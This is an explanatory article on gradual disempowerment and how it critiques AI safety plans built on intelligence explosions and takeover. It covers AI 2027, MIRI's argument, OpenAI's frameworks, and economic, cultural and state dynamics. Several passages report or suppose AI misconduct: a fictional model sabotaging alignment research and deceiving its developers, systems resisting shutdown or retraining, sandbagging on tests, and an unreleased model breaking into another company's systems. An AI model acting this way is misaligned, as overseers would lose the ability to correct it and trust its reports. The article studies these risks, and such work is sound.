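# Gradual disempowerment as a critique of AI safety planning built on intelligence explosions and takeover

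## Why safety planning came to centre on automated research and takeover

Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them step by step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way even if AI improved only incrementally and no AI system ever tried to seize power. They also criticised AI safety, the field that works to prevent AI from causing catastrophes. They wrote that most of the field's work on existential risk responds to two scenarios. In one, people deliberately misuse AI, for example to make a biological weapon. In the other, an AI system with the wrong goals abruptly seizes power. Their criticism applies mainly to the takeover scenario and the plans researchers and companies have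 built around it.

An AI system is aligned when it reliably does what the people directing it want, and misaligned when it pursues something else. Kulveit and colleagues also call an economy or a government aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. In a takeover, AI systems deliberately seize control from humans, usually within a short time. In automated AI research, AI systems design and improve AI systems. Capabilities could then grow very fast, because each improved system would be better at the research that produces the next one. This growth is called an intelligence explosion, a phrase that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good.

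### From automated research to takeover

In this scenario, a company trains its models to be good at AI research because automating part of its researchers' work will let it improve its products faster than its competitors. Each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. If this loop runs fast enough, capabilities go from roughly human to far beyond human within months or a few years. Developers have no reliable way to check what goals such a system has acquired, and at some point one of the systems is misaligned and capable enough to hide it. By the time anyone has proof, the system holds a decisive advantage, meaning that humans could no longer win a contest against it, and nobody can retrain it or switch it off.

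*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, worked this chain out month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. They measure the feedback loop with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI, including the time spent waiting for experiments to finish.

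| Date in the story | State of OpenBrain's research | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 assists human researchers | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches top human experts at building and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most human staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
| September 2027 | Each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

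The multiplier covers only algorithms, which the group takes to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace. The group therefore estimates that a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold.

Research labour also grows far faster than its results. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which the group equates with 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. This yields a multiplier of only 4, because experiments still need computing power and each extra coder adds less than the one before. A high multiplier does not remove physical limits either. In the story, the explosion consists of quickly making improvements that people would otherwise have found slowly. If human researchers would have hit diminishing returns after five to ten years, a multiplier of 100 brings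 the company to the same point in 18 to 37 days.

In the AI 2027 scenario, it takes nine months to get from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. For each stage, the forecasters estimated how long humans alone would need, then shortened that time to account for the expected help from AI. They thought it plausible that events could run up to about five times slower or faster.

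Agent-4 becomes misaligned because its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part of the training aims at honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions it cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that merely look honest. Agent-4 therefore drives research forward and treats its rules as a nuisance. When testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at some alignment research, which suggests that the system had been sabotaging it. Probes of its internal activity also find signs of deception. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. In the darker of the story's two endings, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system.

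From there *AI 2027* runs downhill. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, lobbies well and collects authority, and the story marks December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. In mid-2030 the AI then in charge kills almost everyone with biological weapons. (In the other ending, the company slows down and humans remain in control.)

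Between 2027 and 2030 in the scenario, politicians almost always follow the AI's recommendations, displaced workers collect a generous basic income, and managers only appear to manage. This looks much like gradual disempowerment, but it counts as a takeover because every step serves a misaligned system's concealed plan. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether most of those steps would happen without any such plan.

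The dates matter less than the chain of causes. In a November 2025 note, the group explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true but gives people something definite to examine.

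### The argument that takeover is the default

*AI 2027* depicts one path to a takeover. *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the plainest argument that nearly all paths lead there. MIRI, which has worked on alignment for two decades, published the essay on its website in February 2025 and on the forum LessWrong that August. Its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

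The argument starts from the claim that nothing limits AI to human-level ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons, and engineers can copy and redesign software in ways that are impossible with a brain. The Go program AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of the game to playing better than any human in three days.

MIRI then argues that any system able to finish long and difficult tasks will behave as if it had goals, because it must keep finding ways around obstacles. This does not require feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish has neither, yet no opponent can distract it from winning. Resistance to correction follows from the same property. A system will achieve more of almost any goal if it stays switched on, keeps that goal and controls more resources, so it will treat shutdown and retraining as obstacles to get around.

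Persistence would be welcome if the goals were good, but MIRI expects them to be bad because developers train modern AI systems without writing down their goals. Training shapes behaviour that developers can observe, and many different inner goals could produce the same behaviour. Evolution similarly selected humans only for reproduction, but they developed a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served them well until junk food was invented.

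In MIRI's view, testing cannot settle the matter, because a system under test has no real chance to seize power, and that is the condition that matters. Developers would have to get the first truly dangerous system right on what the essay calls "the first critical try". The contest would be short, since a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human one fits almost two hundred years of thought into a week. Such a system would not keep humans around as trading partners, just as people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars.

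The claim that developers get only one try depends heavily on how fast AI advances. One reader who commented on *The problem* judged takeover about a third as likely if developers had three years to work on nearly human-level systems before anything plainly superintelligent existed. That is one person's estimate, but speed is the right part of the argument to challenge. More time lets developers make mistakes that they survive, so MIRI's case is strongest if they have very little.

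### How the scenario entered the plans

MIRI's plan is a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. The companies instead treat automated research as both the threat and the remedy. *AI 2027* attributes this approach to a 2023 proposal by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, to align the current model with existing methods, monitor it closely, and have it do the research needed to align the next one. OpenAI set up a team for this in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later. MIRI considers the approach unsound because it relies on unaligned systems for the most delicate work.

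Companies needed a way to tell when the dangerous stage was near, so they adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI first published its version, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023. Under the April 2025 revision, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. A model can be dangerous before release. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is in use only inside OpenBrain when it designs its misaligned successor.

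AI self-improvement is one of the main categories in OpenAI's framework, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the 2025 revision also added research into whether a model can hide its abilities, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent its own shutdown. The framework's thresholds remained in use in late 2026, though OpenAI had announced that August that it was rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance.

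The official categories in a companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, closely follow the takeover story. OpenAI published the framework in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements. It sorts models into three tiers under "loss of control". Models in the lowest tier can deceive only in narrow situations and with heavy prompting. Models in the middle tier match an expert human on long projects and can reliably evade detection, even when monitors read their written reasoning. Models in the top tier surpass the leading experts, and monitoring can no longer rule out that they are escaping human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

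Even there, measurement is disputed. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 forum post, objects that the framework gives no clear criterion for the "superhuman research-scientist" that would signal the highest level. It adds that outside organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks and for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but not for self-improvement.

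Sandbagging is one form of what researchers call scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a summary of such research, gives the example of a model deliberately doing badly on a simple chemistry test to avoid deployment. Evaluators want to detect sandbagging early because a model that can fake its results makes every threshold based on tests unreliable.

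Limits on companies' internal use of their own models came later, mostly in response to accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused its staff's access to a model built for long tasks, after failures that its tests had missed. It restored limited access after building new tests and closer monitoring. The same summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no monitoring was running on that model because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI now requires monitoring when its most capable models undergo reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. This adds roughly 20% to the computing cost.

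By the autumn OpenAI was moving the checks earlier still. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run of this kind. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

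In these episodes, models behaved in unsanctioned ways that their makers had not foreseen, much as one would expect from the takeover scenario. But the makers also noticed the behaviour, stopped it and fixed the problems. MIRI expects this kind of trial and error to fail once a system is powerful enough to take over.

### Why takeover comes first

Someone who rejects MIRI's 90% estimate can still rank takeover as the top priority. Nine months would leave governments little time to respond, since many legislatures spend longer than that on a single law. A country can fix a bad tax system after the next election, but if people lost control to a superhuman system, no one would be able to fix anything. Unlike pollution, a misaligned system would also work against attempts to fix it, including by hiding the problem from inspectors.

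Another argument for putting takeover first is that aligned AI could solve other problems later. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe a common "all or nothing" view that people will either fail to align superintelligent AI and lose everything, or succeed and use it to solve all their other problems. On this view, nearly all the value lies in alignment, and work on other problems can wait for much more capable AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the view, arguing that people cannot always hand such challenges to future AI systems. Speed and permanence would justify giving takeover a large share of attention, but leaving nearly everything else until afterwards requires the belief that aligned AI will take care of it.

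### The assumptions in dispute

Kulveit and colleagues question whether takeover should define the problem of AI safety, though they do not argue that it is impossible. They challenge four assumptions.

Planners tend to assume that the danger will be sudden. OpenAI's governance framework, for instance, classifies a risk as systemic if it involves a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident". A slow loss of influence might never produce such an incident.

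In takeover scenarios, the danger also comes from an AI's intentions, so evaluators look for deception and sabotage. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking", which even a perfect test for scheming would miss.

The plans also locate the danger in individual systems. A company tests one model, assigns it a tier and decides whether to release it. An economy may come to depend on many models from different companies even though each model passed its tests.

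This approach to safety planning depends most on the assumption that technical alignment removes most of the danger. Kulveit and colleagues argue that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient", because an AI system that does what its employer asks can still replace people whose work used to give them influence.

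## The core argument and how it works in the economy

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. That July they published a shorter version, *Position* (2025), at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. Both versions deal with societal systems, meaning large structures such as an economy, a culture or a state that turn many people's actions into shared outcomes. On the paper's website, under the heading *Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*, the group sets out its argument as six claims:

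1. Societal systems currently serve people fairly well, in that they mostly reward and produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways: through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and through the systems' dependence on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both of these weaken, and outcomes might drift away from what people want.
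4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively and widen the gap.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others. A company can turn profits into political influence, for example, and use the influence to make more profits.
6. If the systems become more and more misaligned, especially together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme they could not even keep themselves alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

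The argument depends mostly on the claim that societal systems serve people because they depend on people. Replacing people with AI would then remove a protection that nobody designed and nobody is responsible for maintaining. If the claim is wrong, markets and governments could go on serving people as before, even with AI doing nearly all the work. The argument also holds that bad incentives speed up the drift away from serving people, and that because the systems are interdependent, people could not easily use one to repair another.

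The wording also becomes more confident along the way. Kulveit and colleagues write that systems "might" drift if they rely less on people, but that growing misalignment "would likely" end in disempowerment. The list alone does not show that the drift would go that far, which depends on what happens inside each system. The economy is the easiest system to trace step by step.

### Explicit control and implicit alignment

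Explicit control is people deliberately steering a societal system, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a system to serve people, even when nobody intends it to, because it depends on their labour, thought and cooperation. A factory owner who cares only about profit still has to pay wages high enough to attract workers, and loses money if they are too ill or too poorly trained to do the job.

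Implicit alignment may matter more than explicit control, partly because much explicit control depends on it. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott only if the company needs the customers' money. If those needs disappeared, people could keep the legal right to strike and boycott, but neither would have any effect.

Implicit alignment has also limited how badly things can go. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have seized property and revoked rights, and that ideologies have driven people to genocide. But those societies still depended on human effort, so people kept some influence, and a system that failed to meet basic needs would eventually collapse. An economy that ran on AI could keep running even if its people went hungry.

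The group writes that this protection is hard to notice "because we have never seen its absence". Every economy on record has needed human workers. This also makes the claim hard to test, because we can only compare economies that needed workers more urgently with ones that needed them less.

In his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, describes how the economy's scarce resource has changed. For most of history, it was land. Populations grew until the typical worker produced roughly what he ate, and the lords who controlled the land held the power. After the Industrial Revolution, machines multiplied faster than people, labour became scarce, and living standards in advanced countries rose about twentyfold.

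Medieval lords needed peasants as much as any factory owner needed workers, yet the peasants stayed poor. Being scarce seems to have protected workers more than being needed did. This narrows the claim about implicit alignment, but it also makes the danger easier to bring about, because AI could weaken that protection by making labour plentiful, without replacing every worker.

### From wages to what the economy produces

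In today's economy, wages give most people their spending power, and their spending guides what companies produce. Kulveit and colleagues use the United States as a baseline, where consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) and about 60% of the country's income goes to workers. Consumer spending exceeds workers' pay partly because households also live on pensions, dividends and government payments. The paper treats labour's share as remarkably stable, although the official US series has fallen about 19% from its 1960 peak, according to *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026).

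AI weakens people's influence over the economy in two ways. Workers who lose their wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those workers want. Employers who no longer need workers also lose their own reasons to care whether people are healthy, educated and content. A displaced accountant who receives a generous government payment can still influence what companies make by spending it, but no longer has anything an employer needs.

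Korinek rejects the common reply that the process must stop itself because companies cannot sell to people without incomes. He argues that companies can sell to other companies, and that an economy could consist of firms that build data centres, power plants and robots for one another. He describes it as an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines". In a 2026 essay, *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit adds that AI systems might own capital and have goals of their own, in which case economists would have to count their spending as consumption.

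Falling demand could still slow the process. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* models an economy in which income moves from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners of capital, who spend a smaller share. A slump caused by this shift would hurt people but would not restore their influence unless it led governments to act.

### Why employers would replace people

None of this happens unless employers actually choose AI over people. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to, for four reasons.

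Competition is the most familiar reason to replace people with AI. If AI can do a job as well as a person for less money, a company that keeps its human staff has higher costs than rivals that switch. Managers may replace their staff even if they regret it, because companies that hold out will lose business. AI labor can also expand faster than human labor. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, but a company can run another copy of a model as soon as it has the computing power. This means that once AI does one instance of a job well, it can soon do nearly all of them.

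Gaps in regulation also give employers a reason to replace people with AI. Employers who hire people have to follow rules on hours, safety and dismissal, and in many countries they also pay payroll taxes. Few of these rules have an equivalent for AI, and legislatures may need years to write them. An employer might therefore choose AI even for a job that a person does equally well.

People who expect AI to replace a human skill may invest less in it before AI can do the work, which helps bring about the replacement. A student who expects AI to replace translators will study something else, and an agency that expects the same will stop training juniors. Ten years later there are fewer good translators, so AI compares better with the ones who remain.

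The arguments from competition and scale are strong if AI is cheaper and good enough, but the paper assumes this will become true of nearly all work. Korinek estimates that only 10 to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive. Most jobs have some physical part, so replacing most workers would also take a very large number of robots. Governments could also close the regulatory gaps, though a country that did so alone might lose the work to other countries.

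### Why wages could rise before they collapse

The paper includes a graph in which wages climb as automation spreads and then fall steeply. It draws on *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, in which Korinek and Suh (2024) model a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can.

Korinek and Suh break work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. At any moment, machines can do every task below some point in the ranking, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. As machines take over the easier tasks, the economy produces more, and the people doing the remaining tasks become more valuable. But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which pushes their pay down.

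The turning point depends on how much capital there is. Let K be the stock of capital (machines, computers and so on), L the supply of labour, and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ).

The condition means that there is more capital for each automated task than labour for each human-only task. If the amounts of capital and labour are equal, labour stops being scarce when machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, this happens when machines can do ten elevenths of tasks, or about 91%. Wages start falling before that point. In one simulation with this ratio, they rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%.

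Korinek and Suh also simulate how wages would develop over time.

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by about 1% a year but never run out | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation in 5 years | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
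| Burst of automation | Fall quickly at first, but a long tail of hard tasks remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Rising wages are weak evidence that workers are safe, because wages rise early in the 20-year scenario as well as under business as usual. Job numbers may be no better as a warning. Korinek argues that in the longer run most people keep offering their labour, so a fall in demand for it mainly lowers pay.

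In theory, wages can avoid this collapse and grow forever if hard tasks never run out and automation is slow enough for investment to keep up. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. But they also find that scarce natural resources hurt wages. When they assume that resources such as land and minerals account for 10% of output, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario.

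Some economists expect comparative advantage to protect workers. This is the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one has limited time and should use it where its lead is greatest. Kulveit replies that AI does not face this limit in the same way. A busy lawyer hires an assistant because she cannot be in two places at once, but a company can start another copy of a model. The principle still holds, but the wage it guarantees people is then only as high as the cost of running that copy. Kulveit thinks the principle is consistent with a wage of one ten-thousandth of the legal minimum, and at that level hiring a person might not be worth the trouble.

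In a related long-run result, Restrepo (2025) finds that if AI can do all economically valuable work, wages move towards the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker, and labour's share of GDP moves towards zero. That share can approach zero even if wages do not fall. Once labour is no longer scarce in Korinek and Suh's basic model, a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital, so labour's share of output is L / (K + L), where L is the amount of labour and K the amount of capital. Workers receive 10% of output when there is nine times as much capital as labour, and 1% at the same wage when there is 99 times as much.

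### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they can stay well off in absolute terms. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms.

Suppose an economy grows 10% a year for 20 years, while the share of income going to humans falls from 100% to 20%. The economy ends up 6.7 times larger (1.10 to the power of 20), so human income is 6.7 × 0.20, or about 1.35 times what it was at the start. A family could afford a better house and better medical care than its parents had. But if influence over the economy follows income, humans' share of that influence has fallen by four fifths.

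These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on growth. If the economy grows 10% a year for 20 years, people become poorer on average only if their share falls below about 15%. If it grows 2% a year, it expands by about half over the same period, and the same fall to a 20% share would leave people with less than a third of their original income. Averages also don't show how income is divided among people.

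Relative disempowerment could become absolute through prices. People need land, food and energy, and companies that run on AI need some of the same things. Kulveit and colleagues note that human flourishing takes substantial resources on a global scale, which is why they think the process could plausibly end in extinction. Korinek expects wages to fall faster than energy prices, and producing food takes a lot of energy. A 35% increase in nominal income will not help much if the price of food has tripled.

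Relative disempowerment is much easier to argue for than absolute disempowerment, because it requires only that the part of the economy humans don't control grow faster than the part they do. Absolute disempowerment also requires that people lose the political power to claim a tolerable share of output, at a time when a small fraction of it could make everyone rich.

### From lost wages to lost ownership

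Nothing so far explains why the human share of income would fall to 20%. If people own all the machines, they still receive all the income after wages disappear. This gap is the weakest point in the economic argument. The paper gives reasons for employers to replace workers, and economic models support the fall in wages as long as AI can do nearly everything. The paper gives much less support for the idea that people would also lose what they own.

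Korinek and Suh's model cannot show whether automation would disempower people, because it assumes a single representative household that provides all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse in their 20-year scenario, the same household collects the profits of an economy that goes on to grow 18% a year. Other models also assume the answer. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines AI labour as something that people can own, so its earnings go to its owners. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lets AI accumulate capital for itself. As long as AI respects human property, a human economy and an AI economy grow side by side, and the human share of the total shrinks towards zero. That is relative disempowerment, but it follows from the assumption that AI can accumulate capital.

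For this step, Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Millidge compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet they lost their dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries without violence. Factories and railways replaced farmland as the most valuable capital, and most of the gains went to newcomers. Investors today could not protect themselves by buying a share of everything, because much of the growth would come from new companies that outsiders find hard to invest in.

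Small losses also add up. Millidge argues that if the original owners capture 99% of the new wealth in each round of growth and newcomers capture 1%, the owners' share shrinks geometrically. At that rate, it halves in about 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners in real economies probably capture less than half of new wealth, which would make the decline much faster. Fast growth would also shorten each round.

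But the aristocrats lost out to other people. The comparison shows that today's owners may lose out too, but extending it to AI requires the further assumption that AI systems would own property themselves or control it so completely that the legal owner no longer mattered. Millidge concedes that companies have little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that act on their own behalf, though they might end up doing so by gradually granting more autonomy. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the economic argument unconvincing as stated because a small fraction of people would still own capital by default.

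Millidge has a better argument about control. Shareholders already have little say in how managers run a company, because they know less about it than the managers do and each has only a small stake. If AI systems ran companies faster than people could follow, owners might keep their shares and dividends long after they stopped making real decisions. Millidge still expects most people to live better during the transition, which would take decades or centuries, so the essay supports relative disempowerment far more than absolute disempowerment.

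In the 2026 essay, Kulveit criticizes economists for relying on hidden assumptions. If an analysis assumes answers to ten crucial questions, and each answer has a 60% chance of being right, its conclusion has only a 0.6% chance of holding. Readers should be cautious about any long chain of predictions for the same reason, including one from automation to lost wages to lost ownership.

Kulveit objects specifically to the assumption that property rights will continue. A property right is often a row in a database kept by a state or a company, and it is worth something only if the state is willing and able to enforce it. Anyone who takes stable property for granted is, in Kulveit's words, "assuming things about governance and power". This is a fair objection to the models, but it also means the economic argument cannot stand alone. People who had lost their wages could keep their property as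 long as governments protected it, so whether they also lost ownership would depend on whether states still had reason to serve people they no longer needed.

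## How culture and states could drift, and how each weakens the others

Whether governments keep protecting people's property depends partly on what voters and officials believe, and many of those beliefs come from their culture. Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They argue that culture, much like the economy, has served people because it could not exist without them.

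### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

The argument uses an evolutionary model of culture that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed in the 1980s. People copy ideas, habits and values from one another, some more often than others. Some ideas, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who hold them. Others spread more like parasites, by exploiting people's fears or cravings. Ideas can therefore spread whether or not they improve human welfare.

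Still, even a parasitic idea has needed living people to hold it and pass it on, which has limited the harm it could do. A community that adopts a ruinous practice tends to decline relative to its neighbours, and the practice disappears with it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. This protection is slow and crude, and it has not prevented genocides, but a belief that destroyed everyone who held it could not last.

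Earlier inventions changed how people made and shared culture, but a printing press still needed human authors and readers. AI can write a story and choose who sees it, and other AI systems can read the story and build on it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to welcome much of this. For example, few people have a friend with unlimited patience, and an AI companion offers something similar at little cost. Later, opting out may become hard, much as going to court without a lawyer is hard.

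As AI systems copy and pass on more of our culture, ideas may start to spread because models reproduce them easily, whether or not they appeal to people. The paper's example is "Sydney", a personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent this.

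Sydney is good evidence that a pattern can pass from one company's model to another's without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence that AI already influences which ideas survive. People spread the conversations because they found them gripping, and companies suppressed the pattern because they disliked it, so humans made the important choices. Kulveit and colleagues describe the actual harm as small.

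Culture could also change faster, which would be dangerous even if what spread still depended on human taste. Websites already show different versions of a page to different users and keep the one that holds their attention longest. AI could run the same kind of trial on conspiracy theories, political slogans or whole moral systems, and find the versions that spread most easily before anyone knew what they did to people. Societies learn to resist harmful novelties, but they took decades to become wary of spam and social media addiction. If new forms of manipulation arrived every few months, people might never catch up.

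Relative disempowerment in culture could look pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence on the states they live in. Human culture might likewise flourish while AI systems produced most of what people read and watched. Absolute disempowerment would require something more harmful, such as an ideology hostile to people that kept spreading among AI systems after it had ruined its human followers. The harm an idea can do has been limited by its need for people to spread it, and that limit would no longer apply.

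In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that this limit existed and that AI could remove it, but doubts that culture would turn against people as long as they had most of the money. AI might produce nearly all the content, but people would still be the paying audience. Those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who were doing well.

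Kulveit replied in the discussion of the post that this argument treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. Whoever produces most of the culture can therefore change what the audience wants to buy. Kulveit also argued that money protects people less from bad ideas than Davidson suggests. Some anonymous social media accounts influence American political debate and even the opinions of billionaires, Kulveit noted, although the people who run them from India and Pakistan have almost no economic power.

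Another commenter gave a better reason to think that human-friendly culture could compete. French aristocrats read Voltaire, though he mocked them, because nobody on their side was as witty. AI would make wit abundant, so even if 99% of AI-generated content favoured giving power to AI and 1% favoured people, the 1% might still be about as entertaining, and people could choose the side they liked better.

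These replies work best for harms that people can see. Parents will notice when a teenager who watches videos all night is tired at school. But a belief that it doesn't matter who governs in fifty years has no visible victims, and the people who hold it may look as successful as anyone else. Davidson's check also requires people to agree on what doing well means, and they learn that from culture too.

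### What states have needed from citizens

Kulveit and colleagues take their account of the state mostly from historical sociology. Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that states became more responsive largely because rulers relied on their people for taxes and military service, and so had to bargain with them. Margaret Levi pointed out in 1988 that even routine tax collection depends on most people paying more or less willingly, since no government can afford to force everyone.

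On this view, states provided mass education and extended the right to vote partly because they needed productive workers and motivated soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. But needing people can also lead a government to mould them. Agustina Paglayan, whose work on public schooling the paper cites, found that governments often expanded primary education after outbreaks of mass violence, to teach children to accept the existing order.

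AI could reduce each of these needs. A government funded by taxes on wages has a financial reason to keep people healthy, skilled and employed. If AI companies produced most of the country's output, they would also generate most of its tax revenue, and the government would lose little revenue when citizens' skills declined.

A government that badly mistreats the groups its soldiers and police come from risks a coup, and individual soldiers and officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons that reliably obeyed whoever commanded them would remove both restraints. AI surveillance could also identify the organisers of a protest before it began, which would weaken revolt as a last resort.

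Officials use their judgement when they apply rules, and sometimes object to them. An AI system under firm control would not take bribes, build its own following or resign on principle. Kulveit and colleagues note that this makes such systems attractive to governments that put stability first. If AI drafted and interpreted most legislation, the law could also become harder to understand, and citizens might need AI to find out what their rights were.

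Competition between countries would discourage governments from limiting their use of AI, because a state that insisted on human soldiers and planners might fall behind one that did not. Elections could continue. Politicians would still vote on bills, but AI would write the bills and advise politicians on existing law. In the extreme case, states would work only to preserve themselves and treat people as a nuisance to manage.

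Davidson objects that the people in charge would keep their power, so the result would be rule by a few. This objection concerns who ends up in control. There is some historical evidence on the separate question of whether a state serves its citizens less once it needs them less. When Kulveit and colleagues posted the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, one reader asked for more concrete empirical claims and named the rentier state example as one of the few in the paper.

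### Oil money as a test

A rentier state gets much of its revenue from rents that foreigners pay, usually for oil, and only a small part of the population helps to earn them. At times, oil has supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several of their neighbours. A state that lives on AI profits would resemble a rentier state, and this resemblance inspired *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Drago and Laine, which makes an argument related to the paper's. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* sums it up as the claim that states and companies that don't need people won't care about them.

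*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, by the political scientist Michael Ross (2001), is the standard statistical study. It used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Ross rated each country's political system from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured its exports of oil, gas and coal as a share of GDP. He then estimated how these exports affected the rating five years later, after allowing for the country's earlier rating, income, Muslim share of the population and whether it belonged to the club of rich industrial countries.

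An increase of one standard deviation in fuel exports, a typical difference between countries, lowered the rating by 0.49 points. Countries as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other crops did not. This difference fits the idea that a government's dependence on its people matters, because, as Ross notes, farming employs more people and brings the state less money.

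The effect was much weaker in richer countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers enough oil to export $10 billion worth a year.

| Income per person before the discovery | Predicted change in the democracy rating after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 (the sample average) | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

Norway fits this pattern. Its fuel exports were about 13% of GDP in 1995, slightly above Ross's latest figure for Iran, 12%, and Norway remained a democracy. This is reassuring for wealthy democracies that come to rely on AI revenue, at least if their institutions are already strong by then.

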